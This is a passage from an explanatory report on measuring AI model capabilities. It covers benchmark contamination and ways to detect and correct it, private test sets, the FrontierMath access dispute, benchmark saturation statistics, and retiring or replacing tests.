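- any differences between the test that people took and the one the model took
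- the testing conditions, including the resources people could use.

A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. It should also offer another point of reference, such as the scores of earlier models or the judgment of experts. If it uses expert judgment, it should describe how it obtained that judgment.

The problems in this section suggest that evaluators should also report how long people actually spent on each question, how they were paid, whether they answered only in their own field, whether they could use AI, and whether their answers had helped to select the questions. That last detail would have given readers a reason to be cautious about the experts' 81.3% on GPQA Diamond, because the experts' own answers had helped to select its questions.

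Developers don't yet report such details consistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on three frontier models from spring 2025 with the whole STREAM standard, which covers much more than baselines. All three developers included several of the recommended details, but often inconsistently, and a few details were missing from every report. Many details appeared in at least one report, so each developer could improve its reports considerably by copying the others.

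## Questions that models have already seen

Evaluators can rarely reject a model's score just because the model may have seen the questions, since models are trained on much of the public internet and evaluators seldom know exactly which parts. A model that has seen a question may also still answer it correctly from knowledge of the subject. Evaluators therefore want to know both whether the model saw the questions and how much that raised its score.

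### How test questions reach a model

Test questions get into training data most directly through the test file itself, which benchmark makers often post on public sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub. Leaving that file out of the training data doesn't solve the problem, because people quickly copy a new benchmark into other repositories, forums and derived datasets, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes. Even a benchmark with restricted access can leak indirectly, for example when a developer trains a new model on the output of an older one that has seen it.

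Other copies are hard to recognize because they don't repeat the original wording. A teacher may reword an MMLU question for a quiz, a student may translate it for a forum, or a blog post may explain the solution without including the question. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) also lists collections of practice questions that developers use late in training, and the deliberate inclusion of test questions by developers who want to rank higher on a leaderboard.

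A developer can also raise a score without using any of the test's questions, by training on thousands of similar ones. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, call this "benchmaxxing" and reserve "benchleaking" for cases where the test questions enter the training data. They ran two models on 89 programming tasks and on altered versions of the same tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the altered tasks may be harder, so the drop can't all be attributed to practice. People also learn mathematics by practising on similar problems, but a score raised this way is misleading when someone reads it as evidence of an ability that extends beyond that type of problem.

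### Looking up the answer during the test

A model with web access can find the answer while it is taking the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, using six sets of medical questions. They mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an Alibaba model that searches the web and opens pages before answering. They recorded the pages it opened and had another model check whether any gave away the answer.

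The problem was worst on MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions. For 507 of the 2,089 questions (24%), the agent opened a page that revealed the answer. Its accuracy on the whole set was 87% with web search and 72% without. If the 507 questions were about as hard as the others, finding their answers would explain roughly 6 points of the 15-point gain from search. The other 9 could come from legitimate research or from leaks that the check missed.

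Wang, Zhang and colleagues also report that leaks inflated scores by up to 4% on 149 biology, chemistry and health questions from HLE. This figure matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 for which no benchmark-related page turned up (20.8%), but the agent may have scored lower on those 77 because they were harder. The check found only three questions for which the agent had opened a page with the answer, and these could have added at most 2 points to its score.

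The amount of leakage also depends on how an agent searches. Tongyi Deep Research found the answers to fewer than 3% of the questions in MedQA, another medical test. In a trial on 100 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of them. Evaluators therefore can't assume that leakage measured with one agent applies to others.

### Four ways to detect exposure

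Developers can look for **text overlap** by searching their training data for long runs of words from the test. Outsiders usually can't see that data, so they search the web instead. Reddy M and Karmakar searched for 513 MMLU questions and flagged the 13.8% for which the results contained both the correct answer and at least 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. A match shows that the text is online, but not that a model trained on it. The method also misses reworded and translated questions. A German version of the question about the mug of tea shares no eight-word sequence with the English one, but training on it would still expose a model to the answer.

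Another sign is **unusually high probability**. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and it should assign high probabilities to the words of a text it has seen many times. Text in plain, common wording also gets high probabilities, so evaluators need comparison questions in the same style that the model can't have seen. They also need access to the probabilities, which many companies don't provide. A related method is to collect many answers to the same question and see how much they vary. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* that a model they knew to be contaminated gave nearly the same text each time on leaked questions and more varied answers on others. But a model may also repeat itself because a question is easy.

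In a **completion test**, the evaluator gives the model the first half of a question and checks whether it writes the second half word for word. The test can give a false positive because the first half contains clues to the second. For example, anyone could guess that the missing word in "would the reading have dropped as much with a tight ___ on the mug?" is "lid" without having seen the question.

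Reddy M and Karmakar report signs of memorisation on 72.5% of their MMLU questions, but they counted a question if the model filled in one missing word, and assumed that a model would almost never do so without having seen the question. Rebuilding a wrong answer option exactly is better evidence, since a model can't derive it from the subject matter. Five of their six models did so for 13% to 21% of the questions. (The sixth, DeepSeek-R1, scored only 29% on ordinary MMLU questions in their study, which suggests a fault in the test run.) However, a model can sometimes guess a missing option from the others. If they are 10, 20 and 40, the missing one is probably 30.

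The last method is to write **new parallel questions** and compare scores. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They wrote more than a thousand new problems of similar style and difficulty, called GSM1k. Some families of models scored several points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time scored about the same on both sets.

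A gap like this measures the effect on the score directly, even if the developer reveals nothing. But the new questions have to be as hard as the originals. If they are hard enough to lower scores by 5 points, a model that never saw the originals will look contaminated. A gap also can't show whether the model saw the original questions or only practised on similar ones. And a model that had memorised GSM8K but could also solve every new problem would show no gap, so its contamination would be missed.

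None of these methods is reliable enough to certify that a model has not trained on a benchmark's questions. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested three recent statistical methods on models that had gone through several stages of training, as commercial models do. The methods solved 201 of 335 detection problems, or 60%. They could detect differences between model families, but none could reliably identify which part of a benchmark a model had trained on. The paper concludes that open records of the training data are still the best basis for calling a test clean.

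Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting "no contamination detected" as a result limited by the method and the evaluator's access. An audit should also give the detector's false alarm rate and the time between the benchmark's release and the model's training data cutoff. A test published after the cutoff can't have been in the data, although its questions may have been online earlier in another form.

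### Why reasoning models are harder to check

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Developers don't publish the worked reasoning they train these models on, so anyone checking whether a model has already seen a question can test it with only the question and final answer.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained small models on half of the questions in six benchmarks, including GPQA, and tested how well ten detection methods could tell that half from the other. They scored each method by how often it ranked a randomly chosen seen question above a randomly chosen unseen one, a measure on which random guessing gives 50%.

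Right after the exposure, the best method averaged 89% on one model and several others did moderately well. After a further stage of ordinary training for reasoning, all of these methods did worse, and some fell close to 50%. The models had not forgotten the questions, since most of the gain in their scores remained. In a second experiment, models that could already reason well were exposed to the questions at the end of training, and almost all the methods then performed at about chance.

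This is partly because the exposed models also became more confident on unseen questions of the same kind. Detectors rely on a difference between seen and unseen questions, and little difference remained. The experiments used models far smaller than frontier models, so the exact figures may not carry over. They are still a good reason to give very little weight to a clean result for a reasoning model, especially since some developers have a motive to take advantage of the detectors' weakness.

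### A model that recites the next question

Qin, Xie and colleagues found much more direct evidence in November 2026. They studied four public base models, meaning models that have learned from a large body of text but haven't yet been trained to hold a conversation. Evaluators usually show a base model a few solved examples, add a test question and stop the model once it has answered. The team instead let the models keep writing.

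After answering a question, any base model will go on to produce more questions in the same format, which it normally makes up. But after ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, answered a question from HumanEval, a programming test, it wrote out the next four problems in the test in their original order. It also reproduced the reference solutions and a spelling mistake, "examble", from one of the problems, though none of this text was in the input.

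The team repeated the procedure on 20 benchmarks. It counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, all the options or accompanying text, and the recorded answer. It ignored differences in capitalization and spacing.

| Share of questions reproduced in full | ERNIE-5.5-Flash | MiMo-V2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 73.8% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
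| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 80.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 5.1% |
| GPQA, main set | 34.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MMLU | 6.9% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The GPQA figure is for the main set of 448 questions, so ERNIE reproduced about 155 of them. It is very hard to explain how a model could reproduce that many graduate-level questions, with all four options and the correct answer, unless it had trained on them. ERNIE also recited questions in the order of the test file, which suggests that the file or a copy of it was in the training data. This doesn't show whether anyone at Baidu put it there on purpose.

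This method occasionally gives false positives, though rarely. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word, so a model given one sentence can construct the other. All four models "reproduced" 13% to 14% of that test, which Qin and colleagues rightly don't count as evidence of leakage.

Requiring an exact match misses many questions that a model has seen. It would not detect a model that had learned a reworded or translated version of a question, or one that knew the question and its answer but had forgotten a wrong option. When the team required only the question to match, ERNIE's figure for GPQA rose from 34.6% to 44.6%. On HumanEval+, which reuses HumanEval's problems with different reference solutions, the figure was 98.8% for the problem alone and 6.1% for the problem with its solution. The 6.1% would greatly understate how much of that test ERNIE had seen.

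The procedure also gives the model few chances to reproduce memorized questions. For GPQA, the team took one continuation per question and cut it off at a fixed length. A model that had seen the questions in a random order would be less likely to continue from one to the next. The zeros in the table therefore don't rule out some exposure, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge.

### Correcting a score for leaked questions

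Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and a model gets 700 right, for a score of 70%. An audit finds that 346 of the questions (34.6%) leaked, and the model answered all of them correctly. It therefore got 354 of the other 654 right. There are at least two ways to report this:

- Count every leaked question as wrong: 354/1,000 = 35.4%.
- Leave the leaked questions out: 354/654 = 54.1%.

The 35.4% is accurate only if the model would have answered every leaked question wrong without having seen it. If the questions had four options each, the model would get about 87 of the 346 right even by guessing blindly, which would raise the total to 44%. The 35.4% is therefore useful as a lower limit, provided that the audit found every leak.

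The 54.1% estimate is based on the assumptions that the leaked questions were as hard as the rest and that the model hadn't seen any of the others. If the leaked questions were easier, so that an unexposed model would get 70% of them right, it would score about 60% on the full test. If the audit missed some leaks, 54.1% is probably too high.

Qin and colleagues use the harsher rule for what they call the Anti-Hack score. Averaged over the 20 benchmarks, it lowers ERNIE from 85.2% to 68.6% and moves it from first to last of the four models. They publish enough detail to calculate the other figure as well:

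| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | GPQA, main set | GSM8K | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 59.2% | 91.2% | 98.6% |
| Leaked questions counted as wrong | 32.8% | 17.2% | 14.2% |
| Leaked questions left out | 50% | 86% | 97% |
| Best original score among the other three models | 50.9% | 85.3% | 95.8% |

With the leaked questions left out, ERNIE does about as well as the best of the other models on all three tests. It loses its lead on GPQA, but it no longer looks much weaker than the others. It fell to last place largely because it was marked wrong on hundreds of leaked questions that it might have answered correctly anyway. Its true level could still be lower than its scores in the third row, since the matching misses some leaks. OpenBookQA has only 73 questions left, which is too few to separate 97% from 95.8%.

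The GPQA scores also show that a model can recite a question and still answer it incorrectly. When tested in the usual way, ERNIE correctly answered about 118 of its 155 leaked questions (76%).

### How much does exposure add?

Exposure to the questions seems to have raised ERNIE's score on GPQA by about 9 points, from 50% to 59.2%. This estimate comes from whichever questions happened to leak. A controlled study can give a better estimate because researchers choose in advance which questions the model will see.

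*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) did this in September with questions that a model cannot work out. Each question shows a small piece of program code or a database query with one value missing, along with a meaningless reference code and four possible values. A private register records the correct value for each reference code. A model that hasn't seen the register can only guess, so it should score 25%.

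Singh wrote 2,048 such questions, half about databases and half about Python programs, and used two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. For each model and subject, one copy trained on the register entries for half of the questions and another copy on the entries for the rest. Both copies then answered every question. They had the same amount of training, so the difference between their scores on each question shows the effect of having seen the answer.

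| Model and subject | Not exposed | Exposed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, databases | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 points |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 points |
| Gemma 4 31B, databases | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 points |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 points |

All four gains are too large to be due to chance. They are also surprisingly small, given that each copy was trained on each record 32 times. By the usual correction for guessing, the exposed copies had learned only about 4% to 14% of the answers.

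The size of these gains depends heavily on the set-up, though. Singh ran the copies with the effect of the extra training scaled down, to between 0.28 and 0.44 on the scale used, and chose a high temperature for one of the four cases. Different settings would presumably have given different gains. Real leaks also tend to happen in the main body of training, where a question may appear once or hundreds of times among trillions of words. Real questions leave less room for improvement too, because a model that already gets 90% right can gain at most 10 points. LeakScale is therefore good evidence that exposure alone can raise a score, but its gains of 3 to 11 points don't show how much to subtract from a GPQA score.

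Earlier studies found effects that varied just as much. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found that between 1% and 47% of the questions in six multiple-choice tests had leaked onto the web. Models did significantly better on the leaked questions in ARC and HellaSwag, but leakage had little effect on MMLU. Wang, Li and colleagues deliberately exposed four small reasoning models to test questions at the end of training, which raised their GPQA scores by 2 to 9 points. Singh also cites 2026 work by Schaeffer and colleagues, in which the effect grew with the number of copies of the test in the training data and depended on model size and the stage of training.

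The effect of contamination varies so much that there is no standard amount to subtract from a score. Subtracting the share of questions that leaked could overcorrect. If 30% of a test is online, the gain could be anything from zero to 30 points.

### Defences and what they cost

Evaluators can try to keep the questions out of the training data, or make it less useful to have seen them.

| Defence | What it helps with | Cost or weakness |
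|---|---|---|
| Marker strings | Test files that end up in training data by accident | Developers have to look for them, and many copies lack them |
| Private sets | Almost every route through the public web | Outsiders can't check the questions or the key |
| Newly written questions | Anything the model read before their publication | Experts have to keep writing, and scores from different editions aren't directly comparable |
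| Rewording | Recall of the exact text | It can change the difficulty, and some of the memory survives |
| Blocked search results | Looking up the answer during the test | Blocklists miss pages and may remove useful sources |

A marker string is a long random sequence of characters that benchmark makers put in their files. Developers can search their training data for it and delete any document that contains it. If a model can recite the string, it has probably trained on one of those documents. Adding a marker string takes almost no effort, but it relies on developers cooperating and on everyone who copies the questions also copying the string. GPQA's files contain one, but ERNIE still learned at least a third of the main set.

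Rewording questions takes little effort because a language model can do most of it. But in LeakScale, Singh found that rewording barely reduced the gains from exposure, which were still 3.2 to 10.3 points. Changing the names and structure in the code as well reduced them to between 2.8 and 5.6 points. The choice of rewriter can also distort the results. When Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o paraphrase 100 MMLU questions, the average score of their six models fell by 5 points, but GPT-4o's own score rose by 9. GPT-4o may have written versions that were easier for it to answer, so the falls for other models can't be attributed to memorisation alone.

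Writing new questions avoids this problem, and a model can help. *JudgeAgent* (2025) describes a system in which one model interviews another and makes up follow-up questions as it goes. When the researchers deliberately trained models on the original questions, scores on those questions rose much more than scores on the follow-ups. But nobody has checked a completely new question, and if a model writes both question and answer during the test, there is no time for two experts to solve it independently. Questions by human experts are slower and more expensive to produce, and Hou and colleagues point out that they can leak as soon as they are published.

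Hou and colleagues study an alternative that keeps the old questions and suppresses memorised answers while the model is writing. Researchers often judge such methods by whether the contaminated model's average score returns to that of a clean model, but a correct average can hide serious errors. If a method pushes the model's score 20 points too low on half of the questions and leaves it 20 points too high on the other half, the average is exactly right even though no question has been corrected. Hou and colleagues instead compare the two models question by question, and find that earlier methods worked much less well than their averages suggested. Outside an experiment, however, there is no clean copy of the model to compare with.

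For models with web access, the simplest defence is to block sites that host benchmarks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn that blocking Hugging Face leaves forums, question banks and exam-preparation sites open. A longer blocklist will start to remove pages that a user could legitimately learn from. They recommend running the test in a closed environment without benchmark pages and publishing a record of every search and every page the model opened. A closed environment makes the result less like ordinary use, but publishing the record doesn't have this drawback and lets other people find leaks that the evaluator missed.

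### Private sets and outside scrutiny

A private set is the strongest protection against leaks through the web, and it can reveal whether a public set has leaked. HLE's organisers withheld a set of questions that Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* page describes as equal in quality and difficulty to the public ones. If a model scores 50% on the public questions and 40% on the private ones, it has probably seen the public ones or trained on something close to them. With 2,500 public questions and, say, 500 private ones, a gap of less than about 5 points could plausibly be due to chance.

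The private set can do this only if someone publishes the results. The same Scale AI page lists dozens of models but states that it doesn't report scores on the private questions. Its readers therefore can't use the private set to judge whether the public scores are inflated.

Private questions also don't stay entirely private once evaluators use them, because testing a company's model normally requires sending the questions to the company's computers. The company doesn't receive the answer key, but it could record the questions and have its own experts solve them. Evaluators can require the company to promise not to keep the questions, but they usually can't verify that it complies.

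Keeping questions private also prevents outsiders from checking them, as with FrontierMath, where errors went undetected. They also have to trust whoever holds the questions. One compromise is to publish a random sample of the private set, so that outsiders can estimate how many of the remaining questions are faulty, and to replace the published questions with new ones.

A developer can also have privileged access to a benchmark, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, when earlier models had solved around 2%. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, which some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known. Epoch AI said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier, and conceded that it should have been more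 open with contributors. It also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping some back to test models independently.

When Epoch AI tested the public release of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. This doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the problems, because the released model differed from the one in the announcement, OpenAI may have given its version more computing time, and the set of problems had changed. A developer that keeps a promise not to train on problems can still use them to choose between two versions of a model, and the chosen version will then tend to score higher on those problems than on new ones. Critics had no way to check whether OpenAI had done either, and OpenAI could not easily prove that it hadn't.

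An evaluator can avoid most of this dispute by withholding a large enough part of the test from every developer, including any that funds it, and reporting the score on that part separately. Before anyone publishes a score, the evaluator should also disclose who funded the test and who has seen the questions.

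## When a test no longer separates models

Keeping questions private protects a test from leaks, but the test will still stop separating models as they get better at what it measures. When Epoch AI checked developers' own GPQA Diamond scores, the 2025 models from xAI, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta ranged from 67% to 87%. On Vals AI's list of September 2026, the best models from the same seven developers score between 91.2% and 95.5%. The range has shrunk from 20 points to about four, which is a difference of eight or nine questions.

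A test is saturated when it no longer separates the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) also requires those models to be close to the highest score the test allows, and calls a test stagnated if the best models merely score alike. This definition doesn't refer to human performance. Models can all outscore people on a test and still differ widely from each other, though Scale Labs describes MMLU and GPQA as weak signals of progress because frontier models match or exceed human level on them.

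Ulurmak and Kurban point out that saturation also depends on which models are compared. Mistral's best model on Vals AI's list scores 68% on GPQA Diamond, so the test still separates it from the leaders.

### Plateaus below 100%

The best models can all get similar scores well below 100%. This may be because the answer key has errors, which limit the score even a perfect model can get, or because the models all lack the same ability. If a fifth of the questions require reading a circuit diagram and no current model can read one, the best models will all score about 80% until someone builds a model that can.

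LiveBench's makers regularly replace its questions, but the test barely separated the top models when Akhtar and colleagues examined it. The top five all scored about 79%, within 1.1 points of each other. Akhtar and colleagues interpreted this as a limit of the models at the time, not as mastery of the tasks. The result also shows that replacing questions doesn't guarantee that a test will separate models, since new questions of the same kind can be just as easy or just as impossible for every model.

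### How quickly the scores rose

The scores below come from different evaluators, so they are most comparable within a group. Vals AI ran most of the GPQA Diamond tests, using prompts with and without worked examples.

| Test and conditions | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MMLU** | 2020 | GPT-3 | 43.9% |
| | January 2025 | Best models | Over 90% |
| **GPQA Diamond**, first results | November 2023 | GPT-4 | 38.8% |
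| **GPQA Diamond**, run by Vals AI | May 2024 | GPT-4o | 50.3% |
| | 2024 | o1 | 73.2% |
| | November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 91.7% |
| | February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.5% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the later models | 95.2% |
| **HLE**, all questions, no tools | Early 2025 | o1 | 8.0% |
| | 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% |
| **HLE**, tool use not specified | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 48.4% |
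| **HLE**, run by Artificial Analysis | August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% |
| **HLE**, text-only questions | Early 2025 | o3-mini | 13.4% |
| | 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 40% |
| **HLE**, 149 science and health questions, with web search | 2026 | Tongyi Deep Research | 24.8% |

Most dates in the Vals AI rows are those of the model versions, but the last is the date of the list. The best score rose by 45 points between May 2024 and February 2026, then stopped rising. Developers released many stronger models over the next six months, but none beat Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on this test.

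According to Live Science, HLE's makers thought that models might pass 50% by the end of 2025, but none had done so by mid-February 2026. In August, Artificial Analysis reported scores of 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 54.9% for Claude Opus 5. The 0.6-point gap is smaller than the standard error of either score, which is about one point on 2,500 questions. Claude Fable 5 also ran with an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as a fallback, which may have contributed to its score.

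People often mix up the different kinds of HLE score. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* criticizes other leaderboards for combining full-test results with text-only results, and many of them for leaving out models with tools. Zoom has an interest in this, since its own leaderboard is for systems with tools, but the criticism is fair. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)* covers an early version of HLE in which 87% of the questions were text-only. A model that got 50% of those right and 30% of the questions with images would score 47.4% on the full test, so quoting its text-only score instead would make it look 2.6 points better.

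Even scores from the same evaluator can shift without any change in the models. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated several tests, including HLE, and scores rose slightly because the grading had become more reliable.

### Why questions near the ceiling reveal so little

A question can't help rank models if they all get it right or all get it wrong. Questions that only some models get right are more useful.

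Suppose a model's chance *p* of answering a question correctly rises with its ability along an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve. A small improvement in ability then raises *p* in proportion to p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. The element of luck in a single right-or-wrong answer has a variance of p(1 − p) too. Statisticians measure the information in an answer as the square of the signal divided by the variance of the noise, so here

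information = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p).

| Share of comparable models that solve the question | Information, p(1 − p) | Questions needed to match 100 that half the models solve |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.0291 | 859 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 119 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 526 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 2,525 |

A question that 95% of models solve carries about a fifth as much information as one that half of them solve. The 3% row roughly matches GPT-4o's score on HLE in early 2025.

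This may seem to conflict with the fact that scores near the ceiling have smaller standard errors. The errors do shrink, but the differences between models shrink faster. Take an improvement that multiplies a model's odds of a right answer by 1.65, on a test of 198 questions:

| | Model starts at 50% | Model starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Score after the improvement | 62.2% | 96.9% |
| Gain | 12.2 points | 1.9 points |
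| Standard error of the gain | 4.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Gain divided by its standard error | 2.5 | 1.0 |

The same improvement is clearly visible in the first case and indistinguishable from luck in the second.

On GPQA Diamond, scores of 94% and 96% differ by four questions. Suppose exactly one of the two models is right on ten questions, the higher-scoring model on seven and the other on three. Two equally good models would split those ten questions at least that unevenly about 34% of the time.

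The average score doesn't determine how informative a test is, because *p* is defined for each question. A test on which every model scores 50% could consist of 100 questions that they all solve and 100 that none of them can. It would seem to leave plenty of room for higher scores, but it wouldn't separate any of the models.

### The study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues wanted to know which kinds of test last longest. They chose 60 text-based benchmarks, mostly from developers' reports and widely cited papers, and recorded 14 properties of each, such as its age, size and authorship. They then measured how tightly the top five models were bunched:

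R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²).

The index is 1 if the top five models have the same score, and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks, 14 of which were very high. HLE had an index of 0.22, while MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, had 0.92.

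Their standard error is unusual. The normal formula divides by the number of questions, but they divide by its square root, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. A test of 2,500 questions therefore counts as if it had 50. Their data include the scores of the top five models on GPQA Diamond, and Vals AI's list gives newer ones, so it is possible to see how much this matters:

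| Top five models on GPQA Diamond | Gap between first and fifth | Index by the study's formula | Index with the normal standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the study's data | 4.8 points | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| Vals AI, September 2026 | 1.5 points | 0.97 | 0.64 |

Both formulas show that the test has become more saturated, but they give different starting levels. (The study's data also list GPQA Diamond with 564 questions instead of 198, which would lower its 0.88 to 0.80.) When Akhtar and colleagues tested the effect of the formula by switching to the normal standard error, the order of the 60 benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% stayed in the same category. The figure of 29 out of 60 is therefore much less reliable than the ranking.

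The links with design features were mostly weak:

| Feature | What the study found |
|---|---|
| Age | 42.9% of tests under two years old were saturated, against 54.5% of those over five years old; the trend was not statistically significant |
| Number of questions | Larger tests were less saturated |
| Expert authorship | Tests by experts were less saturated than others of similar age |
| Private questions | No clear difference between 4 private and 56 public tests |
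| Open answers | No clear difference between 31 open and 28 closed tests |
| Several languages | Less saturated, but these tests were also 16 months younger on average |
| Questions built from templates | No significant difference between 14 tests with templates and 46 without |
| Popularity | No significant link with citations after allowing for age |

The result for size follows partly from the formula. If the top five models span 5 points at around 80%, the index is 0.92 for a test of 100 questions and 0.46 for a test of 10,000. More questions do make it easier to separate models, but the study would have found a link with size even if large and small tests had the same spread of scores.

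Expert authorship is the most promising feature for someone designing a test, but the evidence for it is only a comparison of existing benchmarks, and experts may simply have written harder questions. Four private tests are far too few to support the abstract's claim that public test data make no difference to how long a test lasts. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all private tests that are saturated would run from 15% to 85%.

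Keeping the questions private may make little difference, because a model that has learned more chemistry will do better on a chemistry test whether or not the questions are secret.

### Separating all models or only the best

*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected the scores that developers reported for 117 models between 2025 and April 2026. It rated 158 benchmarks on how well they separated models, how much room they left for higher scores, and how many capable models had been tested on them.

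| Benchmark | Overall rank | Pairs of models it separates | Range of the middle 80% of scores | Room left | Models reporting a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 1 | 91% | 29.5 points | 62% | 56 |
| SimpleQA | 3 | 93% | 46.0 points | 50% | 27 |
| AIME 2025 | 16 | 89% | 34.5 points | 11% | 61 |
| MMLU-Pro | 57 | 75% | 14.4 points | 17% | 47 |
| GSM8K | 140 | 62% | 13.7 points | 8% | 10 |

"Room left" is the average share of marks that models missed, with stronger models given more weight. It has its own column because a test can separate most pairs of models but have little room left at the top. This is true of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, which is much better at telling a strong model from a weak one than at ranking the strongest. Even so, more than half of the 117 models have a reported score on it.

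The figures for separated pairs are based on a lenient threshold. Zhu and colleagues count two models as separated if their scores differ by more than 2% of the benchmark's observed range. If the scores span 15 points, a difference of just over 0.3 points is enough. HumanEval, an old programming test, separates 100% of pairs by this rule, but it has reported scores for only four models.

### Retiring a test

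Vals AI has stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models because the test is saturated, but it keeps the results for 138 models online. The decision to stop is reasonable because the top five models are three questions apart and the best score hadn't improved in six months.

Models may never get a perfect score on a test with faulty questions, so waiting for one could delay the test's retirement indefinitely. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that test makers set the conditions for revising or retiring a test while they design it. For example, the makers could agree to retire it once the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models has been too small for the test to detect for three major releases in a row. Requiring several releases makes them less likely to retire a test during a temporary plateau.

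Retiring a test also makes it harder to compare new models with old ones. Models released after September 2026 will have no GPQA Diamond score from Vals AI, so nobody can use that list to compare them with models from 2024. A compromise that takes little work is to keep running the old test on one or two models a year.

### Keeping part of the test

Evaluators can also drop questions that no longer separate models. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and every model solves 800 of them. Of the other 200, model A solves 140 and model B solves 160. The models score 94% and 96% on the full test, but 70% and 80% on the harder 200 questions. The gap grows from 2 points to 10, although the difference is 20 questions in both cases. Dropping the easy questions therefore adds no evidence about which model is better, but it cuts the cost of running the test by 80%, and the evaluator can spend the savings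 on repeated runs or new questions.

A subset of a test can give better evidence than the full test if it leaves out questions with faulty keys or unclear wording, which add noise. In the latest version of its index, Artificial Analysis includes HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version of HLE, and lists the full HLE among its legacy tests. Half the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Models answer each question once in their own words, without tools, and a language model compares the answers with the key. The HLE-Diamond score makes up 10% of the index.

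The best models scored about 55% on HLE in August, so it still had difficult questions. A stronger reason to use a smaller set is that experts dispute many of HLE's answers. Scores on the smaller set are less precise, with a standard error of 1.6 points at a score of 50%, compared with 1.0 for the full 2,500 questions, but cleaner questions can justify this loss.

What a subset's scores mean depends on how its makers chose the questions. Removing questions that current models solve would lower every score and repeat the selection problems HLE had at the start. Keeping only questions on which strong models agree with the answer key would remove many faulty items, but also some that are sound and very hard.

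### Writing a harder test

Researchers usually respond to saturation by writing harder questions, as Phan and colleagues did with HLE when MMLU no longer separated frontier models. A harder test separates models only if some of them can answer some of its questions.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put this in a formula. The power of a question to separate the best models is

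φ(difficulty − ability of the best models) × (1 − exposure).

Exposure runs from 0 for a question that is new to developers and models to 1 for one that is completely predictable. The function φ is largest when a question's difficulty matches the models' ability, and it falls as the question becomes easier or harder than that. As models improve, more of the questions in a fixed set become too easy, and only the hardest are still useful.

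Esposito and Zhang argue that replacing those questions gets more expensive at an increasing rate, because few people can write a question that is just hard enough for the latest models and also has a checkable answer. They also expect companies to spend too little on good tests, since most of the benefit goes to others. The first argument is plausible, but they assume the rising cost in their model instead of proving it. AI systems could reduce some of the cost by helping people draft and check questions, as they did in the repair of FrontierMath.

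A harder test may also measure a different ability. A question can be hard because it takes a long chain of reasoning or because it requires obscure knowledge, such as the anatomy of a hummingbird bone. If evaluators move from MMLU to HLE, they can't plot a model's scores on the two tests as a single series without some way to link them.

### Linking many tests on one scale

School examiners have long had this problem, because pupils in different years sit different papers. Their solution, item response theory, estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the pupils together. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. In the basic model, a model with ability *C* takes a test with difficulty *D*, and its expected score is

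score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

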